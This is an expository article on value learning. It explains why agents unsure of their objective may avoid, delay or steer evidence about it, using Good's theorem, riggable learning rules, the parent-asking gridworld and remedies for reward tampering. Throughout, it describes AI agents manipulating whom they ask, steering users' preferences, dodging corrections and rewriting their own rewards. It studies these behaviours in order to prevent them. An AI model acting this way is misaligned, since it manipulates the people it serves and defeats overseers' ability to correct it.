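# When value-learning agents have reasons to avoid or steer evidence about their objectives

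## Learning an objective from evidence, and why free evidence should help

In value learning, an AI agent starts out unsure what objective it should pursue and learns this from people. An objective is whatever an agent tries to bring about, written as a reward or utility function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Most designs give the agent one such function. A value learner instead assigns a probability to each of several candidate functions and revises those probabilities when people answer its questions, make choices in its presence or correct it.

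Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, covers whether a value-learning agent will want evidence about its objective. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. The proof applies to evidence about anything, including the agent's own objective. But it rests on assumptions, and an agent that violates one of them may expect to do better by not asking a question, delaying it, or influencing the answer.

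### Why designers leave the objective open

People are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the legend to explain why a designer might not trust any stand-in for human preferences. An agent with a fixed reward function may also be hard to control, because it can often collect more reward while it is running and so has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. If the agent is instead unsure what people want, it can learn from someone reaching for the switch, since that person probably dislikes what it is about to do. The off-switch game formalizes this reasoning in a small model of an agent that can ask before acting.

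The wider model behind it is the assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which one human and one AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. Because they share it, they have no conflict of interest, and any problem between them comes from the information each has or lacks.

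Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, contrast learning an objective from evidence with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to produce outputs that people approve of, as shown by a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Approval of a single output tends not to reflect its later consequences. The contrast is easy to overdraw, since a thumbs-up is also evidence about what someone wants. The two approaches differ in whether the system treats the rating as the thing to maximise or as evidence of what the person wants.

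*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions an assumption behind the mathematics below, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Making the agent uncertain about which function a person has does not solve this problem, because the agent still assumes that the person has one. Good's theorem does not address this objection either, since it takes a list of candidate objectives as given and assumes that the right one is on it.

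### What counts as evidence

Almost anything a person does can count as evidence about their objective. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the different kinds of evidence a common form by treating each as a choice from a set of alternatives. In a comparison, the set is explicit, and the person picks one of two options. In a demonstration, the person picks one way of doing the task from all the ways open to them, though nobody lists the alternatives. When someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm off its path, the alternatives are the other pushes they could have given. Answers and ratings can be treated the same way. The agent then infers which objective would have made the person's choice likely.

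How far it gets depends on its model of the person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have a human and a robot build a four-block shape together, starting from two stacked blocks. For shape A, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The human places a block at the side. Suppose the robot assumes that the human works as if alone and picks evenly among the good moves. If it gave shape A probability $b$ beforehand, it now gives it

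$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, the result stays below one half, so the robot goes on to finish shape B, and the human has no move that can stop it. A robot that expects the human to choose moves partly to inform it concludes from the same placement that the goal is A, because someone who wanted B would have used the top. Both robots apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they make different assumptions about how the human chooses moves.

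### Avoiding, delaying and steering

Suppose an assistant has to order dinner for Alice, doesn't know whether she wants curry or salad, and could ask her with no downside. If it orders without asking, it avoids evidence. If it guesses tonight and plans to ask her tomorrow, it delays evidence. If it waits to ask until she has walked past the curry house, or words the question so that "curry" is the easy reply, it steers evidence by changing which evidence arrives or what that evidence indicates.

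An observer can notice that an agent avoiding evidence asks too little, but an agent that steers evidence may ask a great deal and seem eager to learn. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) is an early account of this danger. The title refers to an agent manipulating the process by which it acquires its values.

The assistant can steer Alice's preferences as well as her answers. It might get her to say "curry" while she still wants salad, or it might lead her to want curry. The second changes the fact that the agent is uncertain about, whereas learning only moves the agent's probabilities towards it. An agent that scores itself by how satisfied Alice ends up can raise its score by learning her preference or by changing it, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

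*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases. In one, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, but the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but perfectly content. In another, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's current values rate the first exposure at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his values at the time, will always convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

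Using the preferences Bob had at the start fixes the problem if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count, and find that each either permits influence the person would object to or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics alone may not determine which version of Bob's preferences to use.

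Many models exclude this problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In its model, the human's preferences can vary from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Good's theorem needs a similar exclusion.

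### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything the bettor knows, including that fact. On the theory Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct, so he asked why a bettor should use the one based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's three-page reply, which is that more evidence leads to choices with higher expected utility. Torsell finds an earlier version of this idea in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also left one in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage had proved one in 1954.

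Let $H_1, H_2, \dots$ be the possibilities the agent is unsure about, exactly one of them true. For a value learner, $H_i$ can be "candidate objective $i$ is the right one". Write $u(a, H_i)$ for the utility of act $a$ if $H_i$ holds, and let $E_1, E_2, \dots$ be the possible findings, exactly one of which will turn up. Then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u(a,H_i)\;\;\ge\;\;\max_a \sum_i P(H_i)\,u(a,H_i).$$

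On the left side, the agent looks at the evidence, updates by Bayes' rule on exactly what it learned (conditionalization), and takes the act that is then best. On the right side, it takes the best act without looking first. The value of information is the left side minus the right.

To prove this, let $a^*$ be the best act without the evidence. Since $a^*$ is still available after any finding, the best act given that finding has at least as high an expected utility as $a^*$ does. Averaging over the findings, weighted by their probabilities, gives $a^*$ its original expected utility, because $\sum_k P(E_k)P(H_i \mid E_k) = P(H_i)$. So choosing after seeing the evidence has at least as high an expected utility as choosing without it. The gain is strictly positive whenever no single act is best after every possible finding.

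Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with an analogy. Suppose a government chooses one tax regime for the whole United States to maximise total net income. If it could instead choose a regime for each state separately from the same menu, the total could not fall, because every state would get a regime at least as good for it as the national one. Each state corresponds to a possible finding. Ahmed and Salow also stress that the guarantee holds only in expectation. A tip about a horse can mislead, and a bettor who follows it may lose money they would otherwise have kept.

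### When the unknown is the objective

*Cake, or death!*, a post about value learning, gives a small example. An agent assigns probability one half to each of two objectives. Each cake it hands out is worth 1 under the first objective, and each death is worth 1 under the second. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and before doing either it can ask its programmer, for free, which objective is right.

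If the agent doesn't ask, making a cake has expected utility 0.5 and causing three deaths has 1.5, so it chooses the deaths. If it asks and the programmer always answers truthfully, then half the time it makes a cake worth 1 and half the time it causes three deaths worth 3, for an expected utility of 2. Asking therefore adds 0.5, all of it from the case in which the programmer answers "cake" and the agent changes its choice.

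The result changes if the agent mistakenly judges its future acts by its present half-and-half mixture of objectives, even in the branch where the programmer has told it which one is right. It then values the cake it would make after hearing "cake" at only 0.5, and the three deaths it would produce after hearing "death" at 1.5. Asking averages 1 and not asking gives 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask, even though the answer would be reliable and free.

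Suppose the programmer is right only part of the time and the agent may ignore the answer. At 90% accuracy, asking is worth 1.8. At 75% it is worth exactly 1.5, the same as not asking, because the agent does just as well by choosing the deaths whatever the answer. Below 75% the answer is useless but never harmful.

This suggests ranking sources by how informative they are, and the statistician David Blackwell worked out when that is possible. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without looking at the truth again. For example, an answer that is right 75% of the time is a garbling of one that is right 90% of the time, because someone could produce it by flipping the better answer at random some of the time. Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026), is that one signal is at least as valuable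 as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

The word "every" matters because many pairs of signals can't be ranked. One such pair comes from a programmer who is right 80% of the time and another who half the time gives a certainly correct answer and otherwise says nothing. The table shows what the agent can expect with each programmer when it can produce three deaths and when it can produce only one.

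| What the agent hears | One cake or three deaths | One cake or one death |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| An answer that is right 80% of the time | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| A certain answer half the time, otherwise silence | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| An answer that is always right | 2 | 1 |

The two middle rows swap order between the columns. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so which one the agent should prefer depends on what it has to decide.

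### Why a Bayesian cannot plan to be persuaded

An agent with a favourite among its candidate objectives might hope to collect evidence in that objective's favour. If it updates by Bayes' rule it cannot expect to succeed. For any hypothesis $H$ and any planned observation,

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,P(H \mid E_k) = P(H).$$

An agent's current probability for a hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely it is to end up with each. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names this principle and illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers treated both a bad life and a good life as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. This reasoning violates the principle, because if a finding raises the probability of guilt, its absence must lower it.

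The possible shifts in an agent's belief need not be the same size. An agent that is 90% sure its user wants cake rather than death might ask a source that is right 90% of the time. It has an 82% chance of hearing "cake", which would raise its confidence in cake to about 99%, and an 18% chance of hearing "death", which would lower it to 50%. The likely small rise and the less likely large fall balance exactly, so its expected confidence stays at 90%.

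Good's theorem also follows from this principle in another way. Let $p$ be the probability that cake is right. The most the agent can expect to get is the larger of $p$ and $3(1-p)$, which traces a V-shaped line as $p$ varies. Evidence can move $p$ up or down, and because the line bends upwards, the average value across the agent's possible new beliefs is never below the value at its current belief. At $p = 0.5$ the value is 1.5, while the average of the values at 0 and 1 is 2, the same numbers as before. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, uses this kind of argument to show that the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent learns. The agent could learn from a glimpse, a conversation or a spell of thinking, provided it regards the experience as a way of learning, so that its present beliefs match the average of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards.

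A badly built value learner can fail that condition. *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that knows its programmer will answer "cake" but updates its probabilities over objectives only when the answer arrives. Asking would lead it to make one cake, worth 1, while staying silent preserves its current mixture of objectives, under which three deaths are worth 1.5, so it never asks. A reader's comment objects that an agent that knows the answer should already believe it. This is a good objection, because the problem seems to go away if each "possible world" includes what the programmer would say if asked. The post's remedy is to require that no action can predictably shift the probability of any candidate objective. A learning rule that violates this requirement is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change which objective it expects to end up with.

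Conservation applies only to an agent's expectations about its own beliefs, not about someone else's. *Information Validates the Prior* proves, under some conditions on the signals, that if Anne and Bob start from different beliefs, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to hers. An assistant may therefore have good reason to expect that it can persuade its user, even though it cannot plan to persuade itself.

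### The assumptions

Good's theorem holds for an agent that meets all of the following conditions.

1. Evidence is free. Looking costs no money, time or opportunity, nor anything else the agent counts as a cost.
2. Learning leaves the options and the objective unchanged. Skyrms's example is a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. A question that alters what Alice wants breaks this condition too.
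3. The agent maximises expected utility. The guarantee can fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes. It also fails for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows for the plausible existing decision theories of that kind.
4. The agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose by the same objective. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst act.
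5. Only outcomes carry value, and beliefs do not. The utility $u(a, H_i)$ depends on the act and on the truth, with no term for how it feels to know.
6. Nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Emmons and colleagues note that in games between competitors, shared knowledge can leave every player worse off.

The fourth condition is stronger than it looks. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real system can at best approximate it, and a sophisticated system may know this about itself. If there is any probability that the agent will fail to conditionalize, then there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

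Even perfect updating may not guarantee that free evidence helps if the evidence is imprecise. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. An observer who glances at it learns the position only to within one step, so if the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even when it is actually odd. Likewise, when the position is even, the observer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose the observer is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar on odd and the other a dollar on even. The observer would decline both without looking, but after looking will always buy the losing bet, and can work this out beforehand.

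Good's proof requires that exactly one of the possible findings is true, but here the findings overlap. Philosophers dispute whether evidence ever behaves this way, and Ahmed and Salow grant that the description of the clock is open to challenge. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make the act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that. The observer at the clock would do well to bet on odd exactly when the hand points to an odd number, but glancing at it leads the observer to bet on odd exactly when the hand points to an even number.

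## An agent that chooses which parent to ask

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence does not change the agent's objective. A value learner can easily break this assumption, because its designers may define the objective as whatever people tell it, and the agent usually has some choice about whom to ask and when. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the problems this can cause. "Online" means that the agent acts on its reward function while still learning it, so it may be able to collect more reward by changing what people tell it.

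The running example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and that parent's answer settles the question. Banking is the easier objective to satisfy, so a child that ends up with the banker objective scores 10, while one that ends up with the doctor objective scores 1.

The paper also gives the example of an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user types it correctly. The algorithm therefore has a reason to tell the user the password.

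### One rule, three sets of beliefs

Let $h$ be the complete history of what the agent does and hears, and let $R$ be a candidate reward function. A learning rule $\rho$ gives each candidate a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ once the history is complete. The child's rule gives the banker objective probability 1 if either parent said "banker", and 0 if either said "doctor".

Ideally, the right objective would be a fact that was there before the child asked. Let $\mu$ stand for an environment, which here is a pair of answers that the two parents would give, and let $\xi$ be the agent's prior probabilities over environments. A rule is uninfluenceable if there is some way $\eta$ of assigning reward functions to environments such that

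$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

An agent with such a rule is only estimating which environment it is in. Its actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but they can't change $\mu$.

A weaker property concerns averages. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its plan for what to do in every situation, and let $h_m$ be what has happened so far. The reward function that the agent expects to end up with is

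$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

The rule is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from every point in the history, and riggable otherwise. The child's rule is riggable exactly when the chance of ending up a banker depends on which parent it asks. Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable, but some unriggable rules can be influenced.

The child's one rule can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

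| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks its father | Class of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

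If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask, but it still isn't learning a fact. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the banker objective certain, and asking the father makes the doctor objective certain. If a fact about this environment settled the matter, it would have to make both objectives certain, which no assignment $\eta$ can do.

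A designer can't tell which class the rule belongs to by inspecting only the code that updates the objective, because the class depends on the agent's beliefs about the people it can ask. Those beliefs will change as the agent learns more about those people.

### The child on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a gridworld, a four-by-three board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east, and the agent asks a parent by stepping onto their square. Money lies one step north and is worth 10 under the banker objective. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 under the doctor objective. Each turn subtracts 0.1 under both objectives. If the agent asks neither parent, its objective stays an even mixture of the two.

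The experiments used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. They compared the standard agent, which uses the child's rule, with one that pursues whatever the mother would say if asked. The mother's answer served as the correct objective for judging the results.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Value by its own learned objective | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the comparison agent |
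|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already knows that its mother will say "banker". But its rule changes the objective only once the answer is part of its history, so it takes five turns to walk to her and back to the money. The comparison agent takes one step to reach the money. The loss is only 0.4, but it is strange because the direct route is better under both objectives.

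The second row is a plain case of avoiding evidence. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", and asking would lower its score by only a few tenths of a point. But asking would leave it with the doctor objective, under which it can earn at most 1. If it stays silent, it keeps the even mixture and values the money at half of 10. It then scores 4.9 under the mixture, but −0.1 under the doctor objective that it knows it would have had after asking.

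In the third row, the agent asks its father because he is nearer. Judged by his answer, it gets 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then walks to the wrong square and gets −0.3. Its true average is therefore 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that makes the longer trip to the mother.

These "true" values depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been correct, the agent in the third row would have behaved perfectly, and the agent in the first row would have scored −0.5 for its five-turn trip to the money when it could have had 0.9 from the stethoscope. Under the child's rule, both parents are final authorities even when they would contradict each other. The rule gives no reason to prefer either one, so the agent is free to pick.

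The gridworld mainly confirms arithmetic you could do by hand, but it also shows that an ordinary learning algorithm, with no special ability to scheme, finds these strategies by trial and error. It doesn't show how often the learning rules in real systems are riggable.

### Unriggable rules can still go wrong

An unriggable rule isn't good enough, even though it prevents the agent from making its favourite objective any likelier on average. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess game. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and normally the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does, it will play White exactly when it is rewarded for White not winning.

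The swap leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, so the rule is unriggable. The agent still has reason to make the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is far easier than winning one. After the swap, it always ends up with the opposite of the intended objective.

Armstrong had described a similar problem in 2015, using the agent that is unsure whether its objective is cake or death. Suppose it can make three units of one (the easy one) but only one unit of the other (the hard one), and it will learn which is easy before it acts. It plans to make three units of the easy one, which has an even chance of being right, so its expected value is 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right objective is the hard one, it prefers not to listen, because it would then make one unit of the right thing, worth only 1. The message doesn't favour cake or death on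 average, and the probability of each stays at one half.

The repair is to require balance given any fact, as well as overall. If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every fact $f$ and action $a$,

$$E\big[P(C(u)\mid f,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid f).$$

If an agent meets this condition and knows it would hear "the right objective is the hard one", it already believes that, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a post on the same problem, limits the condition to facts that the agent's action can't affect, and says it is probably sufficient but doesn't prove it. The chess agent fails the condition because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap moves the probability of wanting White to win from 1 to 0. The child whose parents answer independently also fails it, because once we fix what the mother would say, it still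 matters whether the child asks her.

That child's balance is also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* considers what happens if the child finds one parent's diary before asking either of them. If the mother's diary makes her more likely to say "banker" in the child's estimate, while the father's answer stays at even odds, the child can steer the result by choosing whom to ask, and the rule has become riggable. The post contrasts this with a ghost that has already chosen a career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. The probability of each answer would be the same as before, but reading the ghost's diary would shift the child's expectations about both parents equally, because the ghost determines both answers.

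Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the set of environments is large enough, then for any unriggable rule, some uninfluenceable rule gives the same expected reward function after every history. The equivalent rule can involve odd objectives. For the child with independent parents, one such rule uses $\frac{3}{2}R_B-\frac{1}{2}R_D$ when both parents would say "banker", where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor reward functions. This penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent suggested.

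An agent can also exploit an unriggable rule by inventing an answer. *Uninfluenceable agents* traces the problem to agents that randomise their preferences when real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose the cake-or-death agent could let a coin flip set its objective. It would expect an average of 2, the same as from asking a truthful programmer. But the coin flip is unrelated to which objective is right, so the true expected value is only 1, less than the 1.5 from acting while still uncertain. An agent whose rule accepts coin flips as answers assigns the same value of information to the coin and the programmer, and will use whichever comes sooner.

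### Worse by every objective

Riggable rules can lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, which unriggable rules never do. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy does this if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. Suppose the child from earlier, who knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", now faces a penalty of 1 under both objectives for asking its mother.

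| | Score under the banker objective | Score under the doctor objective | Objective it ends up with | Score it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both objective columns. The child still asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1, which come from different objectives. It would make the same choice for any penalty below 9.

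Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning rule is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

The proof relabels the reward functions, much as in the table above. If a rule is riggable, there is some point at which one action leads to an expected reward function $R_1$ and another leads to a different one, $R_2$. The relabelling makes every reward function score the second action exactly one point higher than the first. The new $R_1$ gives 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, and the new $R_2$ gives −1 and 0. An agent that takes the first action ends up with $R_1$ and scores 1, while one that takes the second ends up with $R_2$ and scores 0. The agent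 therefore takes the first action, although both reward functions score the second higher. With an unriggable rule, $R_1$ and $R_2$ would be the same function and the construction would fail. *Reward function learning: the learning process* had earlier stated informally that unriggable learners never choose a policy that is certain to be worse under every candidate.

The relabelling condition matters because a riggable agent may lose no reward under the reward functions it actually has. Without the penalty, the child that asks its mother gives up no reward under either objective. Its learning rule is still just as riggable, and adding a small penalty is enough to reveal this. Testing an agent with one set of objectives therefore can't show that its learning rule is safe with another.

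### Predicting an answer and interpreting it

In *Cake, or death!*, the agent could only ask or stay silent. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* lets it choose whom to ask. Happy Harry always answers "cake" and Gory Gertrude always answers "death". There are 100 Harrys and one Gertrude. Since deaths are easier to produce, the agent has a reason to find Gertrude.

Armstrong also lists subtler methods. An agent could ask people when they are tired, or use a word that it knows they understand differently. If it generalises from examples, it could choose which examples to ask about. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, so the agent could ask about whichever case would lead it towards the objective it wants.

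These agents predict answers in a way that doesn't match how they interpret them, which I. J. Good's ideal agent could never do. The child is certain that its mother will say "banker" and would treat her answer as conclusive, but it gives the banker objective a probability of only one half until she speaks.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, base a remedy on this mismatch. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal, for example by making a sensor always report the maximum. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function. They first show that an agent that does only this ranks actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so it has the same reason to tamper.

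They illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that has two candidate utility functions. The more likely one, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, while the other assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral outcome. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to read 1. An untampered sensor would read 1 after a loss only if the less likely function were the true one, so the agent becomes certain of that function and values its plan at 1.

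Everitt and Hutter therefore have the agent compare two probabilities in every state $s$ that its action might lead to. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will read $r$, allowing for tampering, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability of an honest reading of $r$, given what the agent believes about the utility function. The agent may take only actions for which the two are equal. Under this constraint, the value of an action $a$ reduces to

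$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $C(u)$ is the agent's current probability for utility function $u$. The sensor reading has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. Losing on purpose is now worth $\frac{2}{3}(-1)+\frac{1}{3}(1)=-\frac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

They tried this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. A reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its maximum of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent was permitted to choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

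The method requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is honest. Designers could arrange this by fitting $C$ to the agent's predictions in a few states where they know the sensor is honest. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough for ten utility functions. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if no candidate utility function fits, and their proof covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward.

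### Counterfactual and direct learning

Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy works for any learning rule, and they explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its objective. If it must maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

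Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and define the objective by the histories that this policy would have produced:

$$P(R\mid \eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid \pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

The comparison agent in the gridworld has a default policy of walking east three times, which takes it to the mother, so its objective is whatever she would say. Her answer depends only on the environment, so the objective is uninfluenceable.

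A drawback of this method is that the designers must choose the default. If they had chosen walking west, the father would have become the authority, and nothing in the method favours either direction. They must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the agent can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic correction that adjusts the reward functions after each action so that the expected reward function never changes. This correction can produce odd objectives that nobody proposed, similar to $\frac{3}{2}R_B-\frac{1}{2}R_D$.

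Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this remedy with others using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with arrows running from the agent's decisions, through the things they affect, to its reward. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, so a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

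The example is a grid in which the agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area. The agent's reward function initially rewards rocks instead, but walking past the user corrects this. The agent can also step on tiles that change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. The table shows what the best policy does under each design.

| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both |
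| Judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if its later actions would still follow it | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning: tries to satisfy the user's true objective and treats corrections as evidence about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
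| Counterfactual learning | Predicts the correction the user would have made under the default policy, and gathers diamonds |

The assistance games described earlier are a form of direct learning. In a direct-learning version of the parent example, one career would in fact be right, and each parent's answer would count only to the extent that it depended on that fact. If the mother said "banker" to everyone, her answer would carry no information, and the child would have no reason to walk over to her.

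Everitt and colleagues show that a direct learner can have reason to influence the user's data only to make the data more informative about the true objective. This holds if the data affect the world only through the agent, reveal nothing else about how the world works, and don't enter into the reward themselves. Under similar assumptions, a counterfactual learner has reason only to learn more about what its reward function would have been, so neither learner has a reason to push the answer in a particular direction.

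Wanting more information can still be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The agent would respect whatever it learned, and its learning rule would pass every test above. Although uninfluenceability limits what an agent can gain from an answer, it doesn't restrict how the agent gets one, unless the agent's candidate objectives already penalize the harm involved.

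Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' model of how people's answers relate to what they want. The agent never observes the true objective, so it can't check this model against data. A common model assumes that people act roughly rationally towards their goals, which doesn't describe an answer that the agent has tampered with. With a wrong model, the agent may also dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Counterfactual learning doesn't need such a model if the agent can learn what causes people's corrections and those causes work the same way under the default policy. But an agent that learns this way may ignore a correction that the person wouldn't have made under that policy. For example, a user might object only on seeing the agent about to knock over a vase. If the default policy was to stand next to the user and do nothing, the user wouldn't have objected.

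*Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions the aim itself, arguing that systems inevitably shape the people who use them and that designers should govern this influence responsibly rather than try to guarantee neutrality. If using an assistant changes what someone wants, there may be no fixed fact for $\eta$ to refer to. A designer choosing one version of that person's preferences then has the same problem as one choosing between the mother and the father.

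### Objectives that people can edit

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. That is a problem for designers, who want to be able to correct their mistakes. They could instead fit a reward function beforehand and freeze it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which designers infer a stand-in reward function from choices between pairs of partial histories. The agent can't rig a frozen function, but nobody can correct it either, and according to the paper, the true reward function is too complex to write down exactly.

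Whether trained models would interfere with their rewards is partly an empirical question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak positive signal, based on two studies. In the more relevant one, from 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of cases in the held-out tests, and neither of the two kinds of further training the researchers tried eliminated it. The series of tasks was artificial, so the result shows that models can generalise from milder cheating to tampering with their rewards, but gives little indication of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

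Recent work tries to keep objectives editable while removing the agent's reason to interfere. *MONA* (2025) studies agents that optimise only one step ahead and rely on someone else's approval to account for later consequences. It uses the path criterion from causal diagrams to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them.

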